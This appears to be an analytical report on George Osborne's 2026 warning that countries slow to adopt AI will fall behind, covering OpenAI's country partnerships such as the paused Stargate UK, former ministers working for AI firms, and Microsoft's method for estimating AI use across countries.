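# George Osborne's warning that countries slow to adopt AI will fall behind

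## What did George Osborne say in Delhi?

George Osborne, a former British finance minister, told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that countries left behind in artificial intelligence (AI) would be weaker and poorer, and that their workers would be less willing to stay. He spoke as an employee of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. He runs OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments.

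The warning is about AI adoption, meaning the use of AI tools by a country's people, firms and public bodies. A country can adopt AI without building any, and few countries could build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, make them. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute (chips and data centres), and most governments have little of it. They can pay for access to a frontier model that runs on someone else's computers, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download along with its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need the maker's permission for each use.

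Much of the debate about AI sovereignty concerns that permission. In this sense, AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how people use AI on its territory, and to keep using it if a foreign supplier or government objects. Politicians and companies also use the term in other senses, and Osborne's argument in Delhi depended on one of them.

### The summit and the speaker

The Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Digital Watch's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology as the host. The summit was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after those in Britain, South Korea and France, and the first in a developing economy, as Keating (2026) noted in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that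 the summit drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries, and that more than 85 countries endorsed its declaration.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the summit series in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the dangers of AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings, described a shift by 2026 from safety as the organising idea towards spreading AI and using it for development. The Delhi summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, even though company executives in Delhi were predicting that AI with broadly human-level abilities would arrive soon. Osborne was therefore urging adoption at a summit that already had adoption as its theme. The disagreement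 in Delhi was over the terms on which countries should adopt AI and who should control it.

George Osborne was chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, from 2010 to 2016, and also First Secretary of State in the last year. London Tech Week's speaker biography, *George Osborne*, lists him as chair of the British Museum's trustees and of the Global Advisory Council of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI hired him in December 2025, and The Independent quoted him calling the company "the most exciting and promising company in the world right now". A notice from the business group AGCC, *Former chancellor George Osborne hired by OpenAI*, said he would start the London-based job in January and put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion. In the notice, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributed the hire to a shared belief that AI is becoming critical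 infrastructure.

He had therefore been in the job for only weeks when he spoke in Delhi, and he was there on business. On 18 February OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI for India, an initiative with the Tata Group and other Indian partners, in a country where it already counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. The next day Osborne and Lehane called on India's vice-president, C. P. Radhakrishnan, according to the official record, *Mr. George Osborne, Head of OpenAI for Countries* (Vice President of India). Because his company was announcing partnerships in the host country that week, a listener should expect him to give more attention to the case for adoption than to the case for waiting, though that doesn't make his warning false.

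### What he said, and what others said

Robert Booth reported the remarks in the Guardian on 18 February 2026. Osborne said that governments in other countries feel "Fomo", the fear of missing out, but at the same time fear that adopting AI will make them dependent on foreign-owned systems. He argued that not being left behind is itself a kind of sovereignty, because a country that falls behind ends up weaker, poorer and less able to keep its workers.

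Osborne's job involves meeting ministers, so he is a reasonable source on how they feel. But their fear of missing out is poor evidence that they are missing something, because governments can pick up that fear from one another or from the companies that visit them.

Booth's report also presented these countries as choosing between American and Chinese AI systems. This is Booth's summary, not a quotation from Osborne. It may well be fair, but it doesn't show whether Osborne would rule out, for example, a French model or an open-weight model running in a government's own data centre. The same report included an attack on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but that came from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, not from Osborne.

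### Sovereignty as not being left behind

Osborne's argument about sovereignty is easy to misread because delegates in Delhi did not share a definition of the word. IAPS found three definitions among governments alone: India meant the ability to build AI at home, France meant independence from concentrated technological power, and the United States meant adopting American AI under local control. OpenAI also used the term, promising in its announcement for India to build "sovereign AI capabilities" with local partners.

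Osborne's idea of sovereignty is closest to the American one, but it goes further by leaving out local control. He treats a country as sovereign to the extent that it is strong, and holds that AI makes it strong. This view has some merit. A state with a shrinking tax base and an emigrating workforce can decide little, whatever its formal rights over its own data centres. Small countries have often accepted dependence on foreign technology, such as aircraft or medicines, and had more real freedom of action than they would have had without it.

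Osborne answers a worry about control with a promise about capacity, but a country can gain capacity while losing control. Suppose it moves its tax office and hospitals onto a foreign frontier model and both work better. If the supplier then raises its prices, or the supplier's government orders it to cut off service, the country is less able to resist because the old way of doing the work has gone. Osborne could reply that the gain outweighs the exposure, but a country would have to estimate both for itself, and calling both capacity and control "sovereignty" does not settle the question.

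Osborne also treats the choice as closer to all or nothing than it needs to be. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) studied India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. Osborne agrees, but Joshi also concluded that these nations need not depend on the United States or China. That leaves them many options between building everything at home and buying it all from abroad.

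### Sunak's version

Sunak was also in Delhi, and he too holds posts with AI firms. He advises Microsoft and OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which AGCC noted had appointed him in October 2025. On 18 February, at an event on the sidelines of the summit, he argued that deployment at scale would decide the next phase of the AI race and that India was well placed to lead it. According to StratNews Global's *Sunak Hails India's AI Deployment Edge*, he reasoned that India already has digital systems that reach most of its people, including the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network. He called these "distribution rails" along which AI services could spread quickly.

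Osborne and Sunak want the same thing but describe different obstacles to it. Osborne spoke of governments caught between two fears, while Sunak spoke of public anxiety. At a session with Alexandr Wang of Meta, Sunak contrasted optimism and trust in India with anxiety in Western countries. The Tribune's *Enormous optimism and trust in India* (2026) quotes him as saying that closing this "confidence gap" was "as much a policy task as it is a technical one". He also called for strong security institutions and government oversight to give people grounds for trust. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* describes his main speech as hopeful throughout, with some urgency on safety.

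If Sunak is right that the obstacle is voters and workers who are not convinced AI is good for them, warning ministers about the risks of delay will not do much. His agreement with Osborne on the goal adds little independent support, because both men work with companies that sell AI.

### Four claims

Osborne's warning works as a single thought when spoken aloud. To test it, one has to take it apart into four claims:

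- Countries that do not adopt AI become poorer and weaker.
- Their workers leave.
- The AI on offer is American or Chinese.
- Adopting AI protects a country's sovereignty more than it costs.

"Poorer" could mean that a country's income falls, that it grows more slowly than it would have done with AI, or only that other countries pull ahead. In the last sense, a country might get richer every year and still count as left behind. "Weaker" is always relative, so a country becomes weaker if its rivals gain from AI and it does not, even if nothing at home has changed. Joining the two words makes a relative loss of position sound like a fall in living standards.

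Osborne spoke about workers' willingness to stay, but did not predict that they would leave. For AI to drive emigration, skilled people would have to care enough about working with it, or about the pay that comes with it, to move, and another country would have to let them in. Slow adoption would also have to matter compared with the usual reasons for leaving, such as wages and politics. Brain drain, the emigration of skilled workers on a scale that harms the country they leave, existed long before AI, and the countries that suffer from it tend to be poor for other reasons, so it is hard to tell what slow adoption adds.

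Whether countries can only choose between American and Chinese AI matters more to OpenAI's interests than to the rest of Osborne's warning. AI could make countries richer and keep their workers at home no matter who built it. But a government that accepts those points still has to choose a supplier, and if the only options are American and Chinese, many governments allied with Washington will quickly choose the American one. Open-weight models complicate this choice because a country can download a Chinese model and run it without asking anyone in China, which is quite different from subscribing to a Chinese service.

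The claim about sovereignty depends on all the others. If adopting AI brings only small gains, a country gets little added strength to offset its loss of control. If there are good suppliers outside the two big powers, a country can get much of the gain with less exposure. Osborne's argument would then be a reason to adopt AI in general, but not OpenAI's in particular.

In the reported remarks, Osborne did not say how much adoption is enough, so it is unclear whether a country where half the population asks ChatGPT for recipes would be safe. He also did not give a date or say whether late adopters could catch up. The urgency of his warning depends on this, because a country that adopts three years late and then catches up loses three years of gains, while one that can never catch up loses far more. Nor did he say whether slow adopters would fall behind the United States, their neighbours,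 or what they could otherwise have achieved.

### The message before and after Delhi

Osborne had written about this danger a month before the speech, in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (21 January 2026). "Capability overhang" is the company's term for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. If the gap keeps growing, he wrote, a few countries will pull further ahead while others risk falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". The article compares countries using OpenAI's measurements of how intensively people use ChatGPT in more than 70 of the countries with the highest usage. It is more careful than the speech, describing falling behind as a risk if the gap keeps growing, and it is as much about how deeply people use AI as about whether they use it. It does not mention emigration or a choice between two superpowers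 when it describes the danger.

The January message also makes the word "poorer" harder to interpret. Osborne wrote that income alone does not explain the gap between countries. In an interview that month at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets, he discussed why some countries were outpacing developed nations in their use of AI. Hub Culture's *OpenAI for Countries* gives Pakistan, Vietnam and Morocco as the examples. Adopting ChatGPT sooner is unlikely to make Pakistan richer than Germany. If countries like these are the leaders, the sensible reading of the warning is that slow adopters will be poorer than they could have been, which is a more modest and more believable claim.

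By the summer, Osborne's public engagements had shifted from why countries should adopt AI to how they should do it. SXSW London's organisers billed his 4 June session, part of *From Policy to Practice*, as a discussion of infrastructure, regulation, workforce readiness and tools adapted to local needs. Four days later he was on the programme at London Tech Week for a session on the case for developing sovereign AI in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with a choice between American and Chinese systems.

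In September, at an investment summit in Toronto, Osborne told Bloomberg that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister whom he had recruited to run the Bank of England in 2012, had "one of the clearer plans for AI adoption of a western government" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). He added that OpenAI was looking for data-centre partners in Canada because of the country's energy and land. Those are reasons for putting compute in a country, but they have little to do with whether Canadian firms and public bodies use AI well, which was the subject of the Delhi warning.

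In Delhi he had answered the fear of dependence by pointing to the strength that AI brings. By December he was addressing it more directly. At the Gitex technology fair in Dubai, he offered governments reassurance about control itself, saying that they, not OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions (Cabral, 2026, *Gitex 2026*). But a government can set its own ambitions for AI and still rely on a foreign company for the models it needs to carry them out.

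## What does OpenAI offer governments, and what have they received?

OpenAI for Countries began as a plan to build data centres abroad. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data-centre project it had announced that January with President Donald Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025). Chris Lehane traced the programme to the AI Action Summit in Paris, where several countries had expressed interest in their own Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

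Under the launch offer, OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres within its borders and supply its citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services. OpenAI would also set up a national start-up fund with its own money and money from local investors. The partner country would in turn invest in expanding Stargate, which OpenAI presented as support for American leadership in AI. The company wanted 10 such projects in the first phase and promised to coordinate them with the US government.

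By the time Osborne took over in January 2026, the offer was less about buildings and more about ways of using AI. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the report behind his article that month, sets out the new menu:

- ChatGPT for schools and universities, with training for teachers and research into how AI affects learning
- courses and certificates in AI skills
- accelerator programmes for start-ups
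- help for public bodies against scams, fraud and cybercrime
- work with health ministries on bringing AI into hospitals and clinics
- disaster preparation, such as a flood-warning system that OpenAI was exploring with South Korea's national water authority

These offers are much easier to take up than a data centre, which needs land, a grid connection, thousands of chips and years of financing. A training course can start within weeks. The wider range of offers also made "partner" a less specific term, since it now covers both a government expecting a multibillion-dollar campus and one expecting workshops for small businesses.

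### Who pays

Companies other than OpenAI provide much of the money for data centres. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale, a British data-centre company, would design and build the site and own it in equal shares with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", a customer that buys some of the computing capacity, with an option to buy more later. In Australia, the data-centre company NEXTDC is to develop a A$7 billion campus in Sydney. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the first partner under the programme, also agreed to put money into Stargate sites in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

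Renting capacity is common in the data-centre business and is not improper. But it lets OpenAI put its name to a national project without paying to build it, and a customer that has not yet signed a lease can withdraw at far less cost than the builder can.

OpenAI usually offers governments its software free at first, then charges for further use. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reported that the first stage in Chile is free, but public bodies will have to pay if they decide to develop specific projects. OpenAI made a comparable offer in the United States in September 2026. According to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, it dropped the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for federal, state, local and tribal governments and halved the price of usage. Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for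 California* (2026) reported that California state agencies can now buy ChatGPT on those terms, months after the state struck a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude.

The California case suggests that competition explains part of the generosity. That helps governments while they still have rival bids, but a finance ministry can learn little from a free or half-price first year about what the tool will cost in the fifth, when its staff have built their work around it.

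In its May 2026 agreement with Singapore, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry, according to *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a press release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. OpenAI's January report had named Singapore as a leader in the share of its population using ChatGPT, so this investment went to a country in little danger of being left behind.

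### What a memorandum commits each side to

Many of these partnerships rest on a memorandum of understanding, a document in which two parties record what they intend to do together. Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the British one on 21 July 2025, and OpenAI (2025) announced it the same day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

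The memorandum covers the use of AI in government and business, infrastructure, and sharing technical information about AI models' capabilities and risks. In each area, the two sides agree to "collaborate" or to "identify" something. Almost all the specifics follow the words "may include": projects in justice, defence and education technology, a role for OpenAI in the government's AI Growth Zones (areas designated for data centres), and more information-sharing with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future procurement decisions open.

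The memorandum would be hard for either side to break, because it did not commit Britain to buy anything or OpenAI to build anything. This is arguably a sensible way to begin, since officials can learn about a new technology before they spend public money on it, and other suppliers can still bid. But a company that has spent a year running workshops inside a ministry will know what the ministry wants, and the ministry's staff will know that company's product best. This can help the company win a later contract, even if the memorandum doesn't mention one.

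South Korea's agreement is narrower still. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* reports that the science ministry signed a memorandum with the company to evaluate opportunities for building data centres. In the same set of agreements, the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK hynix planned to raise their output of memory chips, with a target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month, which improved OpenAI's chances of getting the chips it needs.

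### Counting the partners

OpenAI counted 11 partner countries in January 2026. The table gives the main elements of each partnership as the company described them then.

| Country | Main elements in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Argentina | New data-centre capacity; help with modernising public services |
| Australia | Data-centre campus in Sydney; AI training for workers and small businesses |
| Estonia | ChatGPT in every secondary school |
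| Germany | AI tools for government agencies on a cloud service run by SAP and Delos |
| Greece | School pilots, teacher training and a start-up accelerator |
| Ireland | Training for small businesses and founders |
| Italy | Technology, credits and mentoring for start-ups |
| Norway | Data centre running on hydropower |
| South Korea | Joint research; data-centre capacity with Samsung and SK |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centre; Arabic-language research and training |
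| United Kingdom | Data-centre project; wider access for researchers and start-ups |

Six of the 11 partnerships were mainly about data centres. The 11 include partnerships with companies, such as the one with SAP in Germany, as well as governments. OpenAI said the partner countries had more than 350 million people and a combined economic output of about $15.4 trillion. Those totals cover whole countries rather than just the people the programme has reached, so a training scheme for Irish small businesses adds Ireland's entire population and output.

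OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new total since. Singapore and Malta reached agreements in May 2026 and Chile in November, bringing the number to at least 14. Counting OpenAI for India would make it 15. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago had also joined the education programme by January but weren't among the 11. Because some agreements are more substantial than others, the number of partners is less useful to know than what became of particular promises. Malta's agreement gives citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and Abu Dhabi signed four deals in November covering permits and investments, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

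### Stargate UK

The best-publicised of these promises in Britain, Osborne's own country, was a data-centre project that began before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced it on 16 September 2025 as a partnership with Nscale and the chip designer Nvidia. The project was meant to run OpenAI's models on computers inside Britain for work where legal jurisdiction matters, such as public services, finance, research and national security. Its sites would include Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, inside a new AI Growth Zone. The launch coincided with a visit by Trump that brought announcements of £150 billion in investment, according to Reuters figures that TechRound repeated.

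OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would consider renting them, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. The plan is usually described in firmer terms, as 8,000 chips rising to 31,000. By comparison, the plan for Norway was 100,000 chips by the end of 2026.

On 9 April, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it saw "huge potential for the UK's AI future" and would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company was reining in its spending plans ahead of an expected stock-market listing, which may also help explain the pause.

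Both explanations can be true. Constantin noted that British industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much as it does in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland. A company that has to cut spending will start with the expensive sites. But British power was already expensive in September 2025, so either OpenAI had not examined the price closely before the announcement, or it had been willing to pay it and changed its mind.

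The nearest thing to an independent check on the project came from the Guardian in early July. OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the scheme, according to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). According to AInauten's digest of the Guardian's article, *OpenAI’s apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, the newspaper obtained a freedom-of-information reply suggesting that neither OpenAI nor Nscale had ever met the local authorities at Cobalt Park. The digest adds that Nvidia appears to have visited in February 2026, five months after the launch.

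OpenAI's absence alone would prove little, because a customer renting computing capacity may reasonably leave site visits to the builder. But the builder apparently hadn't met the local authorities either, which is harder to explain. A project supposed to receive its first chips within about six months would normally involve many conversations about power, planning and roads.

The Guardian also examined £30 billion of "potential" AI investment that ministers had promoted. Of this, £10 billion was from Blackstone, an American investment firm, for a separate data centre. According to AInauten's summary of the finding, the other £20 billion appeared to be hypothetical, an estimate of what the site would need that no partner had committed to paying. That criticism applies mainly to the government, which had its own reasons to want a large number during a state visit. In its response on the project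 as a whole, which the Guardian quoted, OpenAI repeated its April explanation that regulation and energy costs stood in the way.

Nscale planned a supercomputer with Microsoft in Loughton, Essex, and announced Stargate UK as a separate venture. Reporters had earlier found that the Loughton site was a scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Stan's article mistakenly treats this finding as part of the Stargate UK affair. Grid power may not reach Loughton until the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026), and Microsoft, which was to be the main tenant, has since pulled out, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported. If anything, Microsoft's withdrawal helps OpenAI's case that Britain is a hard place to build, since another large American company dropped a British site in the same year.

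Britain has since received much less from OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people over 18 months, with priority for those not in work or education. If the charity reaches all 25,000, the grant comes to £40 per person.

People in Britain could still use ChatGPT during the pause, and it had more than 20 million users there in January. But Britain lost the prospect of running OpenAI's models on British soil under British law, the part of the partnership meant to give it more control. Osborne argued in Delhi that adoption matters more than this kind of control, though British ministers had evidently wanted both.

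### Estonia and Norway

Under its agreement with Estonia, OpenAI had put its education product, ChatGPT Edu, into every secondary school in the country by January 2026, and more than 60% of teachers were using it weekly for lesson planning, grading and teaching, according to OpenAI.

Both figures come from the supplier, and they measure use. A teacher who drafts a worksheet with ChatGPT every week counts as a weekly user whether or not the worksheet is good. To find out whether pupils learn more, researchers would have to compare similar classes with and without the tool, and preferably test all the pupils without it. OpenAI has promised large-scale research on learning as part of its education programme. The results would be more credible if the researchers controlled the data and could publish unfavourable findings.

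Estonia also shows why software agreements produce results sooner than data-centre agreements. Its schools already had computers and an internet connection, so OpenAI only had to supply accounts and training. In Norway, Nscale and Aker had to raise money and build a site with 230 megawatts of power capacity, which they hoped to expand by another 290. Nscale and Aker also promised the chips, while OpenAI only welcomed the opportunity to be an early customer. Whether OpenAI has kept its own promise therefore depends on how much capacity it has contracted to buy.

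### Chile and Canada

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with OpenAI in California in November 2026. The partnership, which OpenAI announced on 17 November with support from an American export programme, is meant to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups. According to Constantin, the two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, and a joint team will set the goals and a first work plan. They have yet to agree on what each will provide. The memorandum is non-binding and contains no commitment to invest or buy.

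In Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country with such a direct collaboration, although Argentina was already on OpenAI's January list. She may have meant an agreement signed by the government itself, but her claim also suggests that governments want to be first, much as Osborne said.

The debate in Chile quickly turned to data. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) explained that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to enter state databases. In the same report, the researcher Claudia López warned that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. She is right to focus on the later contracts. The free first stage carries little risk, and the important decisions will come when individual agencies start paying for projects, probably with less publicity than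 a signing ceremony.

El Mostrador's opinion column *Lincolao repite el error británico con OpenAI* (2026) was harsher, accusing the minister of knowingly repeating a mistake that London had made unwittingly. The comparison is only partly fair. Both governments signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, but Britain's disappointment was over a data centre, and Chile's agreement doesn't include one. Chile also already had a national AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, before OpenAI arrived. By early December Chile's agreement was less than three weeks old, too recent to have results worth evaluating.

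Canada is at an earlier stage, and the search for data-centre partners that Osborne described in Toronto has given Canadians nothing yet. He praised Canada's energy and land five months after OpenAI had paused Stargate UK over the cost of energy, which shows how the company chooses locations. This makes commercial sense, but it means that data centres will tend to go to countries with cheap power. A poor country with an unreliable grid may be at the greatest risk of falling behind, yet it is unlikely to get a data centre.

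### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI gives public-spirited reasons for all this. It describes AI as essential infrastructure, like electricity, and says that broad access is the best way to help people everywhere. Osborne wrote in January that the programme exists to give more people access to AI and its benefits. At the launch in 2025, the company said it wanted to offer governments a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. Its staff may well believe in these aims, and pursuing each of them would also bring OpenAI more customers.

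OpenAI's most obvious gain is revenue, though government licences alone would bring in little for a company planning data centres on this scale. At the American list price of $15 per user per month, a government with 100,000 users would pay $18 million a year. Usage charges could bring in far more as agencies give AI longer tasks. Pupils and civil servants who learn on ChatGPT may also choose it later, whether they or their next employers pay for it. Britain was already one of OpenAI's five largest markets for paid subscribers and developers when the company announced Stargate UK.

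OpenAI also gains political support. Its January report ends with endorsements from partners, including Greece's development minister, who praised the cooperation as a step towards a more innovative economy. A minister who has staked some reputation on a partnership has a reason to want it to look successful, and may be slower to regulate the partner or criticise it publicly. Friendly governments are also useful to a company preparing to sell shares, because investors value long-term customers that rarely go bankrupt.

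The German technology site heise online took the argument furthest in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, a response to the January report. It objected that wider use would primarily benefit OpenAI, a point the report leaves out, and that OpenAI's usage figures do not show that AI makes countries more productive. It also suggested that OpenAI has an opportunity to become "too big to fail", because if enough governments and companies rely on its services, and switching would be slow and expensive, they will do a lot to keep it from going bankrupt. heise linked this to OpenAI's finances, noting that subscriptions did not cover its costs.

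The phrase comes from banking, where governments have rescued failing banks because their collapse would have brought down other firms. The comparison works less well for most of OpenAI's partners. Greece or Chile could not rescue an American company of that size, and a government does not become dependent on OpenAI by signing a memorandum without buying anything. OpenAI also has competitors, as California's two deals show. A government that lost ChatGPT could move its staff to a rival within weeks for simple tasks such as drafting letters. It would have more trouble moving a benefits system or a hospital service that engineers had built around one company's models.

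A milder version of heise's argument is easier to accept. OpenAI could profit from dependence without becoming too big to fail, as long as leaving would cost its customers more than a price rise. Most of the present agreements are too limited to have made customers that dependent, though Estonia's schools are perhaps the closest. But such agreements are the first step by which a government could become dependent.

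### Former politicians and officials

Osborne is one of several people AI companies have hired who had worked in or close to government. Anthropic, which Sunak advises, hired Matt Clifford in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs. Clifford had been the public face of Britain's strategy for building up its own AI companies, and Sunak had earlier brought him into government work on AI. In America, Dean Ball went from advising the administration on AI policy to a job at OpenAI. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic* (Darling, 2026), an opinion piece for openDemocracy, described these moves as a soft corruption of public life.

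Darling's case is strongest on Clifford, who gained access to Britain's senior politicians and officials as a champion of its start-ups. Those start-ups would now be competing for public contracts against Anthropic, where he is an executive. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body with £800 million to spend on ambitious science, and at first he planned to stay on while working for Anthropic. Darling objected that an Anthropic executive would then see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. After a backlash, Clifford said he would step down but stay on as interim chair for six months. He said nobody had asked him to resign. His stated reason for joining Anthropic was that it took seriously people's wish for real agency over how AI is used.

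Such hires have some merit. Governments can deal more easily with a supplier that employs someone who understands budgets, parliaments and procurement law, and people who leave office need jobs. It is hard to measure what a government loses, because this kind of influence usually consists of a returned phone call or an early meeting, which leave little trace.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers to seek official advice before taking a new job, but only for two years after they leave office. Osborne left the government in July 2016, so the requirement had expired more than seven years before OpenAI hired him. Sunak, who left office in July 2024, was still covered when Anthropic appointed him in October 2025.

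The time limit is based on the idea that a former minister's inside knowledge and contacts become less useful over time. Knowledge of current policy does go out of date, but Osborne's contacts are still useful, since Carney is now prime minister of Canada, where OpenAI wants to build. The rules also aim to protect the British government from improper influence by its former ministers. Much of Osborne's job is to persuade other governments, which the rules would not cover even if they still applied to him.

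### How much an interest should count

OpenAI profits if governments believe Osborne's warning, which is a good reason to check the warning but not evidence that it is false. Vaccine makers profit from the belief that vaccines prevent disease, and that belief is true. Rejecting every claim that benefits the speaker would also mean rejecting much of what OpenAI's critics say, because European AI companies gain when governments worry about American ones.

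Having an interest makes some errors more likely than others. A company with lawyers and a reputation seldom publishes a false number, but it can choose which numbers to publish. OpenAI reported how many Estonian teachers use its product, and would have had less reason to announce that a third of them had given up. A company can also choose wording that is accurate but easy to misread. The phrase "explore offtake" was accurate, and OpenAI broke no promise when it paused Stargate UK, yet many people in Britain thought they had been told that a data centre was coming.

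This matters less where others can check the claims. OpenAI holds the data on how deeply each country uses ChatGPT, and outsiders largely have to trust its methods. But Osborne's larger claims are about national income, emigration and the choice of suppliers. Statistical offices, economists and rival companies collect evidence on all of these, so a government can test most of the warning without relying on OpenAI.

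## How unequal is AI use between countries?

A country can be left behind in AI only if people elsewhere use it much more than its own people do. Microsoft's comparison is the widest, covering 147 economies. It estimates each economy's AI diffusion rate, which is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. Like OpenAI, Microsoft sells AI tools, but it has published its method in far more detail than OpenAI has, so outsiders can see where the figures might be wrong.

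### From Windows computers to whole populations

Microsoft cannot count AI users directly. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimate their number by multiplying three quantities:

> AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a desktop device × a factor for use on phones

The first quantity comes from Windows computers, which send Microsoft diagnostic data unless the user opts out. The data show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because people who rarely use a computer may do most of their browsing on another device. This is reasonable, but it raises the estimate, since some of the people excluded hardly use the internet at all.

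In parts of Europe the vast majority of users opt out of sharing data with Microsoft. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers blend its own AI-use figure with the global one. Suppose a country's opt-in rate is half the average, 50% of the users Microsoft can observe there use AI, and the global figure is 20%. The researchers give the two figures equal weight and enter 35%. This adjustment pulls countries with little data towards the global figure, so a European country near the top of the ranking may belong even higher. Some of the difference between two European countries may also come from how willing people are to share their data.

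For the second quantity, the researchers estimate the total number of PCs and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, then divide that total by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the worst-equipped country gets 0.1 and the best-equipped tenth of countries get 1. The rescaled figure is no longer literally the share of people with a computer. The researchers chose the floor of 0.1, rather than measuring it, to prevent implausibly low estimates for very poor countries.

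Finally, the researchers add people who use AI on phones. StatCounter, a web analytics company, publishes the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic in each country, and the researchers assume that AI use follows the same ratio. They then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both phones and computers. If 20% of people use it on a computer and 15% on a phone, and the two habits are unrelated, 3% do both and the total is 32%. Keen users are probably more likely to do both, so the researchers accept that their totals may be slightly too high.

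The method is weakest for the countries most relevant to an argument about being left behind. In the United States many people own computers, so Microsoft can observe a large sample. In Zambia it observes only the small, atypical group of people who own Windows machines, and uses their behavior to estimate AI use among everyone with a phone. Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five other countries have too little traffic for separate estimates, so they share a single East African figure. Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, a caution that Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats. Yet Russia and Iran are both on Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where use has grown fastest since June 2025.

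Estimates of how a country's AI use changes over time are more reliable than estimates of its level, because most of the doubtful assumptions stay the same from one period to the next.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries and a Global South that includes most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from the company's report of 21 September 2026, which the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) summarised. The ratios are calculated from the other figures.

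| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow in percentage points, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026, an increase of almost a quarter. But the ratio hardly changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South at the start and 1.79 times as likely at the end, and the assumptions about phones and opt-outs could easily produce a difference that small.

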